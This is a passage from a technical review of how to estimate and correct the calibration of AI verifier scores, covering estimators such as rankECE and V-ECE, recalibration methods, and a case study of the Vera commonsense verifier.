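Chatterjee and Barber prove that, for n statements, rankECE does not exceed the true squared ECE on average and falls short of it by at most (V + 1)/n, where V is the total amount by which the calibration gap rises and falls as the score goes from 0 to 1. In one of their examples, the gap alternates between 0.2 and −0.2 over 25 cycles, so the true squared ECE is 0.04. Ten bins would recover at most 0.016 of this, even with unlimited data. With 10,000 statements, rankECE averages at least 0.037.

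They also tested the measure on four sentiment classifiers and 50,000 Amazon reviews. Binning with about 20 reviews per bin gave estimates that stayed too high however large the sample, as expected from the noise floor. Ten bins worked well for only two classifiers, while rankECE was close to the reference value for all four. That reference value was itself a bias-corrected binned estimate from the full 50,000 reviews, so this test is less independent than the accompanying simulations.

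rankECE also provides a test of perfect calibration, and the test shows how little a small sample can detect. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 1,000 statements give rankECE a standard deviation of about 0.006 under perfect calibration. To be significant at the 5 per cent level it must exceed 0.0095, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.10.

### Held-out estimation

Binned ECE is biased upwards because it uses the same labels to judge whether a bin's scores are too high or too low and to measure the size of the gap. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, use different labels for these two steps.

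To estimate calibration error, the labelled statements are split into five parts, and a recalibration function is fit on four of them. On the fifth, the function is used only to decide whether each score is too low or too high. If a statement's score seems too low, the recorded value is the label minus the score. If it seems too high, the recorded value is the score minus the label. This is repeated with each of the other parts held out, and the estimate is the average of all the recorded values.

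The recorded values at a given score average to the true gap if the function picks the right side there, and to minus the gap if it picks the wrong side. The estimate therefore can't exceed the true ECE on average, however bad the recalibration function is. In the example with 200 statements, if the shares in the table are the true rates, the ECE is 0.11. A function that picked the wrong side only for the 40 statements scored 0.95 would lower the expected estimate to 0.09. Mistakes tend to lower the estimate only slightly, because the side is hard to pick mainly where the gap is small.

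The same method can split the error into overconfidence and underconfidence. In the example, each would be 0.055, which is why the confidence version of ECE was so low.

To compare estimators, Berta and colleagues took 176 two-class models of tabular data and replaced the real labels with random draws from a known curve fitted to real outcomes, so they could calculate each model's true calibration error. Most estimators that used the same labels twice overestimated this error on 69 to 98 per cent of draws. The held-out versions overestimated it on 13 to 34 per cent, and the median V-ECE estimate was 84 per cent of the true value.

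However, V-ECE wasn't clearly more accurate overall for this kind of error. Ordinary equal-count binning with 15 bins was statistically tied with it, and the estimators that reuse labels were better at ranking the models on each dataset. The samples had between 915 and 10,177 cases, so the bins were fairly full, and many of the models were already well calibrated. V-ECE is useful mainly because the direction of its error is known. A value clearly above zero is good evidence of miscalibration, but a value near zero could just mean that the recalibration function failed to capture it.

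### Smooth calibration error

Another defect of the ECE, unrelated to sampling, is that it can change greatly when scores change slightly. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a model that has only two scores. Suppose half of all statements are false and score 0.49, and the other half are true and score 0.51. The ECE is 0.49, but moving every score by 0.01, to 0.50, makes it zero. Binned ECE also depends on whether the number of equal-width bins is odd or even. Two bins separate the scores and give 0.49, while three bins put them together and give 0.

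Błasiok and colleagues propose instead measuring the distance from calibration, the smallest average change to the scores that would make the model perfectly calibrated. In this example it is 0.01. That value seems more useful to someone who reads scores as probabilities, since about half the statements scored around 0.5 are true.

Qiao (2026), in *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance*, proves that computing calibration distance exactly is NP-hard in general, even if every label is settled and the whole population is known. There is an efficient method if these conditions hold and every statement counts equally. Estimating the distance from a sample takes a number of labels that grows with the number of possible inputs, which for a verifier are all the statements anyone might write.

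Smooth calibration error is a substitute that is much easier to calculate. We can write the ordinary ECE as the largest possible value of

E[ h(S) × (Y − S) ]

where h assigns each score a weight between −1 and 1. The best choice is 1 wherever scores are too low and −1 wherever they are too high. Smooth calibration error is the same maximum with one restriction: the weights of two scores can't differ by more than the scores do. In the two-score example, the weights at 0.49 and 0.51 can differ by only 0.02, so the result is about 0.005 instead of 0.49. A linear program can compute it, and an estimate accurate to within ε needs on the order of 1/ε² labels.

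Błasiok and colleagues prove that smooth calibration error is within a factor of two of the lower distance, the smallest distance from calibration consistent with the joint distribution of scores and labels. The true distance is at least the lower distance and at most four times its square root. These bounds are loose in practice, since a smooth calibration error of 0.01 implies only that the true distance is between 0.005 and 0.57. Błasiok and colleagues also show that a square-root gap is unavoidable for any measure that uses only the scores and labels, not the statements themselves.

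More practically, the smooth calibration error indicates how much adjusting a verifier's scores could improve them. *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (Fujisawa and Futami, 2025) builds on an earlier theorem that bounds the largest reduction in the Brier score a gradual adjustment could achieve. This reduction is at least the square of the smooth calibration error and at most twice the error. If the error is 0.05, some gradual adjustment would lower the Brier score by at least 0.0025, and none would lower it by more than 0.10.

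Smooth calibration error should not be compared with a published ECE. Suppose a verifier scores half of the statements 0.1, and 20 per cent of those are true, and scores the other half 0.9, and 80 per cent of those are true. Every score is off by 0.1, so the ECE is 0.1, but the smooth calibration error is 0.04. SmoothECE is a third measure. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), it averages the differences between labels and scores across statements with similar scores, and sets the width of that neighbourhood automatically.

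Błasiok and colleagues prove that the distance from calibration is at most the population value of the binned ECE plus the width of the widest bin. With ten equal-width bins, this bound is at least 0.1, so it cannot show that a verifier is closer than that to calibration.

### Brier score and log loss

Brier score and log loss avoid these estimation problems because they don't require an estimate of how often statements at each score are true. Each statement contributes its own penalty, and the average over a random sample is an unbiased estimate of the average over the population. For a statement with score s, the log loss penalty is −ln s if the statement is true and −ln(1 − s) if it is false. If a false statement scores 0.99 instead of 0.90, its Brier penalty rises from 0.81 to 0.98, while its log loss doubles from 2.3 to 4.6. Log loss is therefore the better check on a verifier whose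 extreme scores people will trust, though a single false statement scored exactly 1 makes it infinite.

Neither measures calibration alone, since both also reward separating true statements from false ones, as the decomposition of the Brier score showed. They are most useful in comparisons. The verifier with 200 statements has a Brier score of 0.137, whereas giving every statement the base rate of 0.61 would score 0.238, so the verifier's scores are informative despite their poor calibration. The drop in the Brier score after applying a correction fitted on separate data gives a conservative estimate of the calibration part.

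### Statements that share a question

All the sample sizes above assume independent statements, but verifier benchmarks often include several statements made from the same question, as many of Vera's are. If a question has five answer choices, exactly one of its five statements is true, and a misunderstanding of the question can affect all five scores.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured how this kind of dependence affects the standard error of accuracy for Anthropic's language models. On DROP, a benchmark with many questions about each passage, the standard error that accounts for it was 3.05 times the one that assumes independence, equivalent to having about a ninth as many independent questions. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats each mathematics problem in several languages, and only 1.10 on the reading test RACE-H.

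Miller gives a formula for the corrected error of an average, such as accuracy or the Brier score. For more complicated statistics, a bootstrap is easier. It draws a new sample with replacement from the data, recalculates the statistic, and repeats this a few thousand times to see how much the result varies. Each draw should take a whole question with all its statements. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) proves that resampling whole items gives valid intervals for averages in large samples, and warns that resampling the correlated parts separately makes the intervals too narrow. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), switching from 1,200 individual pairs to the 200 contexts they came from widened the intervals by 11 to 27 per cent.

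Grouping can also make an interval narrower. If every question yields one true statement and four false ones, the base rate is 0.2 in every sample, and an analysis that treats the statements as independent would overstate its uncertainty.

Some analysts resample questions first and then statements within each question. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, found in simulations that this method is too conservative when groups are small, so resampling whole questions is probably better for multiple-choice data. Anglin also found the basic percentile bootstrap unreliable when samples are small and rates are near 0 or 1. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a Bayesian model of the groups when there are fewer than a few hundred data points.

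Bootstrapping binned ECE adds to its upward bias rather than removing it, because resampling adds noise to what is already in the sample. If a perfectly calibrated verifier's binned ECE averages 0.09, the resampled values will average about 0.13, and an interval built from them will nearly always exclude the true value of zero. Bootstrap intervals make more sense for the share of true statements in each bin, the Brier score, or a held-out estimate. Held-out estimation also has to keep all statements from the same question in the same part of the data, or the recalibration function will learn from labels that are related to the ones it is tested on.

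### What a calibration report should contain

Someone deciding whether to read a verifier's scores as probabilities needs at least the following:

- The population the statements came from, its base rate, and the number of questions as well as the number of statements. Miller recommends giving both counts.
- A reliability diagram of the score itself, not of confidence, with the number of statements in each bin and an interval for each share.
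- The binned ECE, with the type and number of bins, next to the value a perfect verifier with the same scores would get.
- A second estimate that doesn't depend on bins and tends to err downwards, such as V-ECE or rankECE.
- The Brier score and log loss, each beside the result for a constant score equal to the base rate.
- AUROC or another measure of how well the scores separate statements. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that uniformly high confidence can produce a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high, and *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) argues for showing this kind of information on the calibration plot itself.
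- Intervals that treat the question as the unit of sampling.
- Separate results for any kind of statement that users will rely on by itself, with the sample size for each.

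## Correcting scores after training

A labelled sample that reveals a calibration error can also help reduce it. Recalibration adjusts the scores without changing the verifier. It needs only scores and labels, so it works even without access to the verifier's internals. The labelled statements should not come from the verifier's training data, because its scores are likely to look better there than on new statements. Testing the recalibrated scores requires a separate labelled set.

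### The main recalibration maps

Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and the bias-only shift all change the logit z and then apply the sigmoid again:

temperature scaling: s′ = σ(z / T), with T > 0

Platt scaling: s′ = σ(az + b)

bias-only shift: s′ = σ(z + b)

The usual way to choose T, a and b is to minimise log loss on the labelled sample. Isotonic regression has no such formula. It works on the score itself, setting s′ = m(s), where m is the function that minimises

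Σ (yᵢ − m(sᵢ))²

among all functions that never decrease as the score rises.

A statement with a logit of 2 has a score of 0.88. Temperature scaling with a temperature of 2 halves the logit and lowers the score to 0.73, which weakens the verdict. A bias-only shift with b = −3 gives a logit of −1 and a score of 0.27, and Platt scaling with a = 0.5 and b = −1.5 gives a logit of −0.5 and a score of 0.38. Both of these corrections reverse the verdict because they move the score below 0.5.

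**Temperature scaling** divides every logit by the same positive number. It corrects scores that are too extreme or too close to 0.5, provided the logits are off by the same factor on both sides. Liu and colleagues fitted it for Vera. It keeps the order of the scores, so AUROC stays the same, and it can't change a logit's sign, so every yes-or-no answer at the 0.5 threshold stays the same too. A logit of 2 becomes 0.2 at a temperature of 10 (a score of 0.55) and 0.02 at a temperature of 100 (a score of 0.505), but no temperature will take the score below 0.5. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) notes that temperature scaling doesn't affect accuracy, which is useful if the threshold is in the right place. But if every statement has a positive logit and only half are true, accuracy is 50 per cent at any temperature.

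**A bias-only shift** adds the same constant b to every logit z, which corrects scores that are all too high or too low by the same number of logits. Choosing b to minimize log loss makes the average new score equal the share of true statements in the sample. The correction for a new base rate was also a bias-only shift, but with b calculated from the two base rates instead of fitted. The shift preserves the order of the scores and the distances between logits, but moves the 0.5 threshold from z = 0 to z = −b.

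**Platt scaling** can do both jobs at once. It is exactly right in one idealised case, where the logits of true and false statements follow normal distributions with means μ₁ and μ₀ and the same variance v. Bayes' rule then gives the log-odds of truth as

((μ₁ − μ₀) / v) z − (μ₁² − μ₀²) / (2v) + ln(π / (1 − π))

where π is the base rate. The number multiplying z is a, and the rest is b. If the variances differ, the formula also needs a term in z². As long as a is positive, Platt scaling keeps the order of the scores. (Names vary: *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls the two-parameter version temperature scaling, so it is worth checking whether a "temperature-scaled" verifier also has an intercept.)

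**Isotonic regression** can correct an error of any shape, provided that higher scores go with higher rates of truth. The earlier example of 200 statements with eight different scores meets this condition. Isotonic regression would map 0.65 to 0.50, 0.85 to 0.65 and 0.90 to 0.95, the observed shares of true statements. Platt scaling can't match all three, because a curve that maps 0.65 and 0.90 correctly would map 0.85 to 0.89.

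If a higher score has a smaller share of true statements than the score below it, isotonic regression merges the two groups. If 14 of 20 statements are true at one score and 12 of 20 at the next, both scores become 26 out of 40, or 0.65. The method preserves the order of the scores except for these new ties, which discard any information in the original difference. It can also produce overconfident scores at the extremes. All 40 statements scored 0.95 in the example were true, so their new score would be exactly 1.

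### How much data each map needs

Suppose 200 labelled statements are split evenly between scores of 0.88 and 0.12, and these scores are already about right. The standard error of the new score at 0.88 is then about 0.023 for temperature scaling or a bias-only shift, and 0.032 for Platt scaling. It is also 0.032 for isotonic regression, which takes the share of true statements among the 100 scored 0.88. If the 200 statements were instead spread evenly over ten scores, isotonic regression would have only 20 labels at each, and its standard error at 0.88 would be about 0.07 before it merged any neighbouring scores. The other maps would still use all 200 labels to fit one or two numbers.

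A couple of hundred labels can be enough to fit a one- or two-parameter map, while isotonic regression probably needs a thousand or more for a similar standard error across the range of scores. But the simpler maps are biased when their shape is wrong, as *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025) points out for Platt scaling.

*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of correction methods, with nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular and image data. It ranks methods by how much they improve the Brier score, because a method that assigned every case the base rate would do well on calibration error alone.

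The three best methods for two-class problems were Platt scaling on logits and two close variants of it. How much Platt scaling helped depended on the original scores. In 13 image experiments, it beat more than 80 per cent of its competitors on average, while the uncorrected scores beat fewer than 20 per cent. In 832 experiments with older kinds of model on tabular data, no method consistently improved on leaving the scores uncorrected. Methods that sort scores into bins often lowered the ECE but made the Brier score worse. A version of isotonic regression that joins its steps with sloping lines beat the standard version. None of the experiments used language models, so the ranking is only a starting point for verifiers.

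It doesn't hold everywhere, either. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) tested five models that predict which telephone customers will leave, and isotonic regression worked best for four of them. Platt scaling halved the ECE of the two worst-calibrated models but made an already good one slightly worse. Temperature scaling failed on models trained with extra weight on one class, which the paper attributes to the two-peaked distribution of their scores. Temperature scaling's lack of an intercept may also have contributed, since reweighting the classes acts like a change of base rate.

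### A model that always answered YES

A misplaced threshold can make a fairly good verifier look useless. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested whether Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, could tell if a conclusion followed from an argument's premises. The model could answer only YES or NO. The 600 valid conclusions came from 30 proof structures, each written out in 20 subject areas. Another 600 were invalid, each made from a valid one by a single change of meaning, usually a negation.

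The model answered YES to all 1,200 conclusions, so its accuracy was 50 per cent. Villuri and colleagues then looked at the margin, which is the logit for YES minus the logit for NO. The sigmoid of this margin is the two-answer variant of P(True). The margin ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887. But every margin was positive, and the average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so the model preferred YES even for the conclusions it ranked lowest.

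Villuri and colleagues corrected the scores by subtracting one constant from every margin (a bias-only shift). They fitted the constant on 29 proof structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for all 30. Accuracy rose from 50 to 81 per cent. The constant was about 2.93, so a conclusion now counted as valid only if the model put at least 95 per cent of its YES-or-NO probability on YES. If the margins in each group were normally distributed with equal spread, the best accuracy possible with an AUROC of 0.887 would be about 80 per cent. The shift therefore achieved nearly all the accuracy that the ranking allowed, and Platt scaling did no better.

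Subtracting the median margin also gave 81 per cent accuracy, and it requires no labels, only the knowledge that half the conclusions are valid. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had much the same effect, bringing the average margin to almost exactly zero and accuracy to 81.4 per cent. However, an older method that estimates the offset from prompts with placeholder text reached only 55.9 per cent.

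The shifted scores give 81 per cent accuracy, but a rough calculation suggests that they aren't calibrated. The median's success suggests an average margin near 2.93, which would make the standard deviation about 0.64. A conclusion one standard deviation above the new threshold would then score 0.65, but under the same normal assumption, about 90 per cent of such conclusions would be valid. Platt scaling could correct this underconfidence with a value of a around 3.5, though it wouldn't improve accuracy.

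The constant also depends on the prompt as much as on the model. When Villuri and colleagues applied it to other wordings of the question, accuracy was 77 to 83 per cent for wordings with similar offsets, but 63 to 75 per cent when the offsets differed by two standard deviations. Anyone who edits a verifier's prompt should therefore refit the correction. For a larger model from the same family, with 4 billion parameters, the threshold was already about right. The model scored 92.3 per cent when restricted to the two answers and 92.7 per cent after the shift.

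### Three reasons for uninformative answers

To work out why a model's yes-or-no answers carry no information, Villuri and colleagues measure the AUROC of the margin and the AUROC of a probe trained on the model's internal activations.

| Failure | Margin | Probe | What could repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | Ranks well | Ranks well | A shift of the threshold |
| Misalignment | Near chance | Ranks well | Access to the activations |
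| Absence | Near chance | Near chance | Neither |

The main problem on the logic task was miscalibration. The probe's AUROC was 0.964, so the margin had also lost some information that the activations contained, but much less than one would infer from the answers. The probe partly relied on the plausibility of the conclusion itself, because a probe given no premises still reached 0.817.

To get a case where the signal was absent, Villuri and colleagues tested the same small model on where an ant would end up after a series of moves on a grid. Each false position was the correct endpoint of some other path, so the position alone did not reveal whether it was correct. On paths of four to six moves, the AUROC was 0.54 for the margin and 0.58 for the probe. The model again output YES every time, as it had on the logic task, but here a correction could recover almost nothing.

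A shift also can't repair a reversed ranking. When the prompt used arbitrary letters instead of YES and NO, the margin of the 4-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.03 in one arrangement, so it ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round. Shifting the threshold left accuracy near 50 per cent. Platt scaling could in principle reverse the order with a negative value of a. Isotonic regression couldn't, because its function can't decrease, and it would instead give nearly every statement the same score.

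### A trust score with few distinct values

Recalibration can also make a score behave more like a probability, even if it was never meant as one. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that uses fixed checks instead of a learned score. The verifier extracts claims from a language model's answer, such as a compound's molecular formula or formation energy, and checks them against databases and physical laws. The trust score is the fraction of checked claims that pass, so an answer with three passes out of four scores 0.75.

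Polat and colleagues tested how well this score predicts whether the model's final value is correct. The model was correct on 81 per cent of 484 held-out items. The ECE was 0.111 for the raw score, 0.060 after Platt scaling and 0.088 after isotonic regression. Recalibration lowered the Brier score from 0.121 to 0.111. Giving every item a score of 0.81 would have produced a Brier score of 0.154, so the raw trust score was already informative.

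An answer with one checked claim can score only 0 or 1, and one with two can score only 0, 0.5 or 1. A raw score of 1 implies certainty, which passing a few checks can't establish. The logit of 0 or 1 is infinite, so Polat and colleagues applied Platt scaling to the score s itself, as σ(as + b). If the score has only two values, Platt scaling and isotonic regression both map each value to the fraction of answers with that score that are correct, assuming that answers that pass are correct more often than those that fail. The result may be calibrated, but it still only distinguishes answers that passed from answers that failed.

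Polat and colleagues ran into this limit when they tried to use the recalibrated score to hold back possibly mistaken corrections on questions about physical constants. Each answer had a single checked claim. The score matched the pass-or-fail flag perfectly, and the safeguard did not hold back any corrections.

A score with few possible values is easier to calibrate, because each value can have many labels. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), models stated their confidence in broad classes, and isotonic regression cut the ECE from 0.16–0.27 to 0.005–0.032. It's a little surprising, then, that isotonic regression did worse than Platt scaling on the trust score. Some values may have had few items, or the difference may be partly due to chance, since Polat and colleagues give no interval for it.

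### Methods with guarantees

Good results on one test set don't guarantee calibration on later statements. The simplest kind of recalibration fixes K bins in advance and replaces each score with the share of labelled statements in its bin that are true. For this method, however, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* proves that with n labelled statements, the new scores have an expected ECE of at most √(K / 2n) for any verifier and any population. With ten bins, the bound is 0.05 for 2,000 labels and 0.02 for 12,500.

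The same book proves that temperature scaling and Platt scaling can't have a guarantee of this kind when scores vary continuously. Both map different scores to different values, so they face the same obstacle that makes the ECE impossible to estimate without further assumptions. The maps that did best in CalArena are therefore among those that can't have a general guarantee.

Venn-Abers predictors return two probabilities for each statement. Vovk and Petej (2012), in *Venn-Abers Predictors*, proposed adding the new statement to the labelled sample and running isotonic regression twice, first with the statement marked false, which gives p₀, and then with it marked true, which gives p₁. The original version also retrains the underlying model for each label, which would be impractical for a large verifier, but a later version keeps the model fixed and repeats only the isotonic regression.

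Suppose the labelled sample is again the 200 statements, and a new statement scores 0.65. Ten of the 20 labelled statements with that score were true. Adding the new one as false gives 10 out of 21, and adding it as true gives 11 out of 21, so the pair is 0.476 and 0.524. For a new statement scored 0.95, where all 40 labelled statements were true, the pair is 0.976 and 1. A wide gap suggests that the labelled sample gives little information about scores in that region. According to *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025), the gap closes as the sample grows.

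The probability that corresponds to the statement's actual label is guaranteed to be perfectly calibrated. We can't tell which of the two that is until we see the label, so the guarantee is useful mainly when they are close. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) overstates the theorem when it says that the interval between them is guaranteed to contain the true probability. For a statement with a settled label, that probability is 0 or 1, and an interval from 0.476 to 0.524 contains neither.

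Users who need a single number often take

p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁)

which gives 0.50 and 0.976 in the two examples. The second figure is an improvement on the score of exactly 1 from ordinary isotonic regression. But the theorem doesn't cover the combined number, and Vovk and Petej advise against discarding the pair, since its width carries information about uncertainty.

Venn-Abers has had mixed results. *Calibration of Natural Language Understanding Models with Venn–ABERS Predictors* (Giovannotti, 2022) applied it to four BERT-type language models on tasks that included judging paraphrases and answering yes-or-no questions. Calibration improved, especially on a large dataset, and the models kept their predictive power. In the tests by Berta and colleagues, Venn-Abers ranked fourth on two-class image problems but barely improved on the uncorrected scores for tabular data.

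All of this assumes that the labelled statements and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent random draws from one population meet this condition. Making five statements from each multiple-choice question violates it if the new statement comes from a different question, but keeping one random statement per question would restore it. New topics or a new source of errors can also violate it. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026), which applies Venn-Abers to predictions of when drivers will change lanes, notes that the guarantee doesn't strictly hold for its predictions and uses the interval's width only as a rough signal of uncertainty.

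## Vera: a trained verifier tested on commonsense benchmarks

Liu and colleagues trained Vera, found that its scores were overconfident, and corrected them with temperature scaling. They then measured low calibration errors on both the benchmarks used in training and new ones. Whether those results justify reading the score as a probability depends largely on which statements they used for training, scaling and testing.

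### From questions to statements

Labelled commonsense statements are rare in ordinary text, so Liu and colleagues made about 7 million from existing sources. Around 6 million came from two knowledge bases, Atomic2020 and GenericsKB, whose entries they took to be true. For each entry, they made three false statements by replacing its subject with a random one from the same knowledge base. Some of these statements are probably true by accident but labelled false, as would happen if the method turned "dogs need water" into "horses need water".

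The other 400,000 or so statements came from 19 question-answering datasets. Each multiple-choice question produced one statement per answer choice, with exactly one marked true. Each yes-or-no question produced a single statement, marked true or false according to the original answer. Liu and colleagues call the statements from one question or entry a statement group.

Vera's developers also added falsehoods written by a small language model to nine of the datasets. The model generated 50 answers to each question, and the developers kept the three least probable, provided that each had a probability below 0.15. They chose that limit by reading examples and finding that answers above it were more often plausible.

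The knowledge-base statements were more numerous but noisier, so Vera was trained on them first and then on the question-answering statements. This worked better than using either source alone or mixing the two. Each stage ran for 50,000 steps of 64 groups, or about two passes over the knowledge-base data and 16 over the question-answering data. Repeating the question-answering data 16 times could easily push a 5-billion-parameter model's scores for those statements towards 0 and 1, which may be one reason Vera was overconfident.

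### The loss that sets the level of the score

Training minimised a weighted sum of three losses:

L = L_bin + L_mc + 0.1 × L_ctr

The binary loss, L_bin, is the log loss of each score. The multi-class loss treats a group as a multiple-choice question and favours a high logit for the true statement relative to the others:

L_mc = −ln( e^(z*) / Σ e^(z_c) )

Here z* is the logit of the true statement, and the sum runs over every statement in the group.

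Adding a constant k to every logit in the group multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by e^k, so L_mc does not change. Suppose the true statement has a logit of 2 and three false ones have logits of −1. The true statement's score is 0.88, each false statement's score is 0.27, and L_mc is 0.14. Adding 3 to each logit raises the scores to 0.99 and 0.88, so Vera would now label all four statements true, but L_mc is still 0.14. The binary loss for each false statement, however, rises from 0.31 to 2.13.

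The contrastive loss, L_ctr, uses the vector h that the language model produces for each statement. It pulls the directions of two vectors together if their statements have the same label and pushes them apart if the labels differ. The output layer computes the logit as z = w·h + b, and neither w nor b appears in the contrastive loss. Training on this loss changes h, and so can change the logit indirectly, but the loss sets no target for the logit.

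Only the binary loss ties the absolute level of a score to how often statements are true. Liu and colleagues found that the other two losses improved Vera's performance on datasets not used in its training. That is a good reason to include them, but the improvement is in telling true statements from false ones.

Multiple-choice questions produce more false statements than true ones, so the binary loss gives the two labels equal total weight within each group. In a group of four, each false statement has a third of the weight of the true one.

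This weighting pushes scores above the true probabilities for statements made from four-choice questions. This follows from the arithmetic, not from any test by Liu and colleagues. A verifier that could not distinguish true statements from false ones would minimise the weighted loss by scoring them all 0.5, even though only a quarter are true. More generally, the loss pulls each logit towards the log-odds in a population where half the statements are true, which are higher by ln 3, or 1.10, than the log-odds in a population made from four-choice questions. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, and dividing by 3 gives 3 to 1, so about 75 per cent of the statements with that score would be true. At a score of 0.5, only 25 per cent would be.

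Equal weights are a sensible default for a general-purpose verifier, since users could apply it to statements with any base rate. But temperature scaling can't remove a constant offset in the logits, so using Vera on a population with a very different share of true statements would also require a bias-only shift.

### Choosing the temperature

Liu and colleagues chose the temperature T that gave the lowest ECE on the combined development sets (data kept out of training) of the datasets used in training. They calculated ECE with ten bins, using the score itself rather than confidence in the predicted label.

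Temperature scaling usually minimises log loss. Minimising ECE instead can favour a temperature that makes the scores useless. A very high temperature moves every score towards 0.5, and the ECE then approaches the distance between 0.5 and the base rate, which is zero if half the statements are true. This problem didn't arise with Vera's pool of up to 61,329 statements, because 34 per cent of them were true and moving every score to 0.5 would have given an ECE of about 0.16.

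*Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026), which compares models for automated decisions, also reports very high temperatures. Several fits on social-science tasks reached the highest temperature allowed, which flattened the probabilities of models whose confidence carried little information.

Using a single temperature also assumes that every kind of statement needs the same correction. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. For the language model Qwen2.5-7B, the best temperature was 0.97 on ARC, a set of science exam questions, and 8.94 on TruthfulQA, whose wrong answers are designed to mislead. A logit of 2 becomes a score of 0.89 at the first temperature and 0.56 at the second. For Gemma3-4B, the best temperatures were 3.24 on ARC and 57.8 on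 TruthfulQA.

Those figures are for confidence that the models stated in words. The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 on every task, regardless of accuracy. Vera's logits come from training on labels and probably track accuracy across tasks better. But Vera's accuracy on the benchmarks used in training ranged from 69 to 98 per cent, so a single temperature fitted to all of them could be too low for the hard ones and too high for the easy ones without this showing in the pooled ECE.

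### The reported errors and the noise floor

Liu and colleagues report that, after temperature scaling, Vera's ECE was no more than 3 per cent on commonsense benchmarks, including those not used in training, and no more than 8 per cent on three sets of machine-generated statements. The scaling improved calibration on the benchmarks used in training, on new ones with similar tasks, and on new ones with less similar tasks.

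Liu and colleagues tested Vera on 29 benchmarks in those three groups, but measured ECE, the basis for the 3 per cent figure, only on the four true-or-false sets. The other 25 were multiple-choice, where Vera picks the highest-scoring statement for each question. Adding a constant to every logit would not change those picks, so multiple-choice accuracy doesn't measure whether the scores are at the right level.

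The table lists the four true-or-false benchmarks and then the three sets of statements generated by the systems SKD, I2D2 and Rainier and labelled by people.

| Test set | Used in training? | Statements | Share true | Noise floor, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | Yes | 2,541 | 48% | 2.3% |
| Spatial Commonsense | No | 1,448 | 50% | 1.6% |
| StrategyQA | No | 229 | 47% | 8.0% |
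| CREAK | No | 1,371 | 50% | 2.4% |
| SKD | Yes | 1,015 | 79% | 3.2% |
| I2D2 | Yes | 13,094 | 47% | 1.1% |
| Rainier | No | 591 | 72% | 4.7% |

The last column is an inference from the published sizes and accuracies, not a result that Liu and colleagues report. It is an upper estimate of the average ECE that a perfectly calibrated verifier would get by chance with ten bins:

0.8 × √(10 × a(1 − a) / n)

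where n is the number of statements. For the four benchmarks, a is Vera's accuracy. For the machine-generated sets it is the base rate, which gives a looser limit.

On CommonsenseQA 2.0, an ECE of 3 per cent is close to what chance alone could produce. The set is large enough to rule out a typical error of 10 points, unless opposite errors cancelled within the bins, but too small to distinguish perfect calibration from an error of a point or two. StrategyQA is too small for its ECE to be very informative. A verifier whose scores were all off by 5 points would average an ECE of about 8.9 per cent there, compared with 8.0 for a perfectly calibrated one.

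The small size of StrategyQA also raises a question about how the results were combined. Liu and colleagues state that an overall figure is the unweighted average over benchmarks. StrategyQA and CREAK are the only two true-or-false sets in the group with less similar tasks, so the group's ECE should be the average of theirs. For a perfectly calibrated verifier, that average would probably be between 3.5 and 5 per cent, but Vera's reported figure is 3 per cent. Luck could explain the difference. A simpler explanation is that the group's calibration curve pools all 1,600 statements in the same bins, which would lower the expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated verifier to 2.4 per cent or less. In that case, the result mostly reflects CREAK, which supplies 86 per cent of the statements.

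### What a constant score would have achieved

About half the statements in each of the four benchmarks are true, so a verifier that gave every statement a score of 0.5 would also have a low ECE. Its ECE would be 1.8 per cent on CommonsenseQA 2.0, zero on Spatial Commonsense, and an average of 1.8 per cent on the other two. It would meet the 3 per cent mark in every group.

Vera is much better than this imaginary verifier because it separates true statements from false ones. Its accuracy was 93 per cent on Spatial Commonsense and 85 per cent on CREAK, where a constant score would get about half right. This accuracy, combined with a low ECE, is evidence that the scores are informative and roughly at the right level. The evidence is weaker for StrategyQA and CommonsenseQA 2.0, where accuracy was 65 and 69 per cent. Brier scores for Vera and for a constant prediction on each set would have allowed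 a direct comparison.

The results on CommonsenseQA 2.0 also reuse data, because its development set was part of the pool used to fit the temperature. This probably made little difference, since the set is only about 5 per cent of the pool and the temperature is a single number fitted to tens of thousands of statements. However, researchers can also use development sets to choose which version of a model to keep, and Liu and colleagues rule that out only for the datasets they did not train on. For both reasons, the new benchmarks are the better test.

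*Benchmarking System One decision models* avoids the reuse by cross-fitting where tasks had no separate calibration data, so each item's temperature is fitted on other items. It also refits the temperatures in every bootstrap sample, so its intervals include the uncertainty in the correction. After temperature scaling, the decision models' ECE on social-science tasks still ranged from 0.031 to 0.105.

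### When most statements are true

An ECE near 8 per cent would be above the noise floor on any of the three machine-generated sets, so Vera was probably miscalibrated on at least one of them. Scoring every statement 0.75 would have given an ECE of 4 per cent on the SKD statements and 3 per cent on the Rainier ones.

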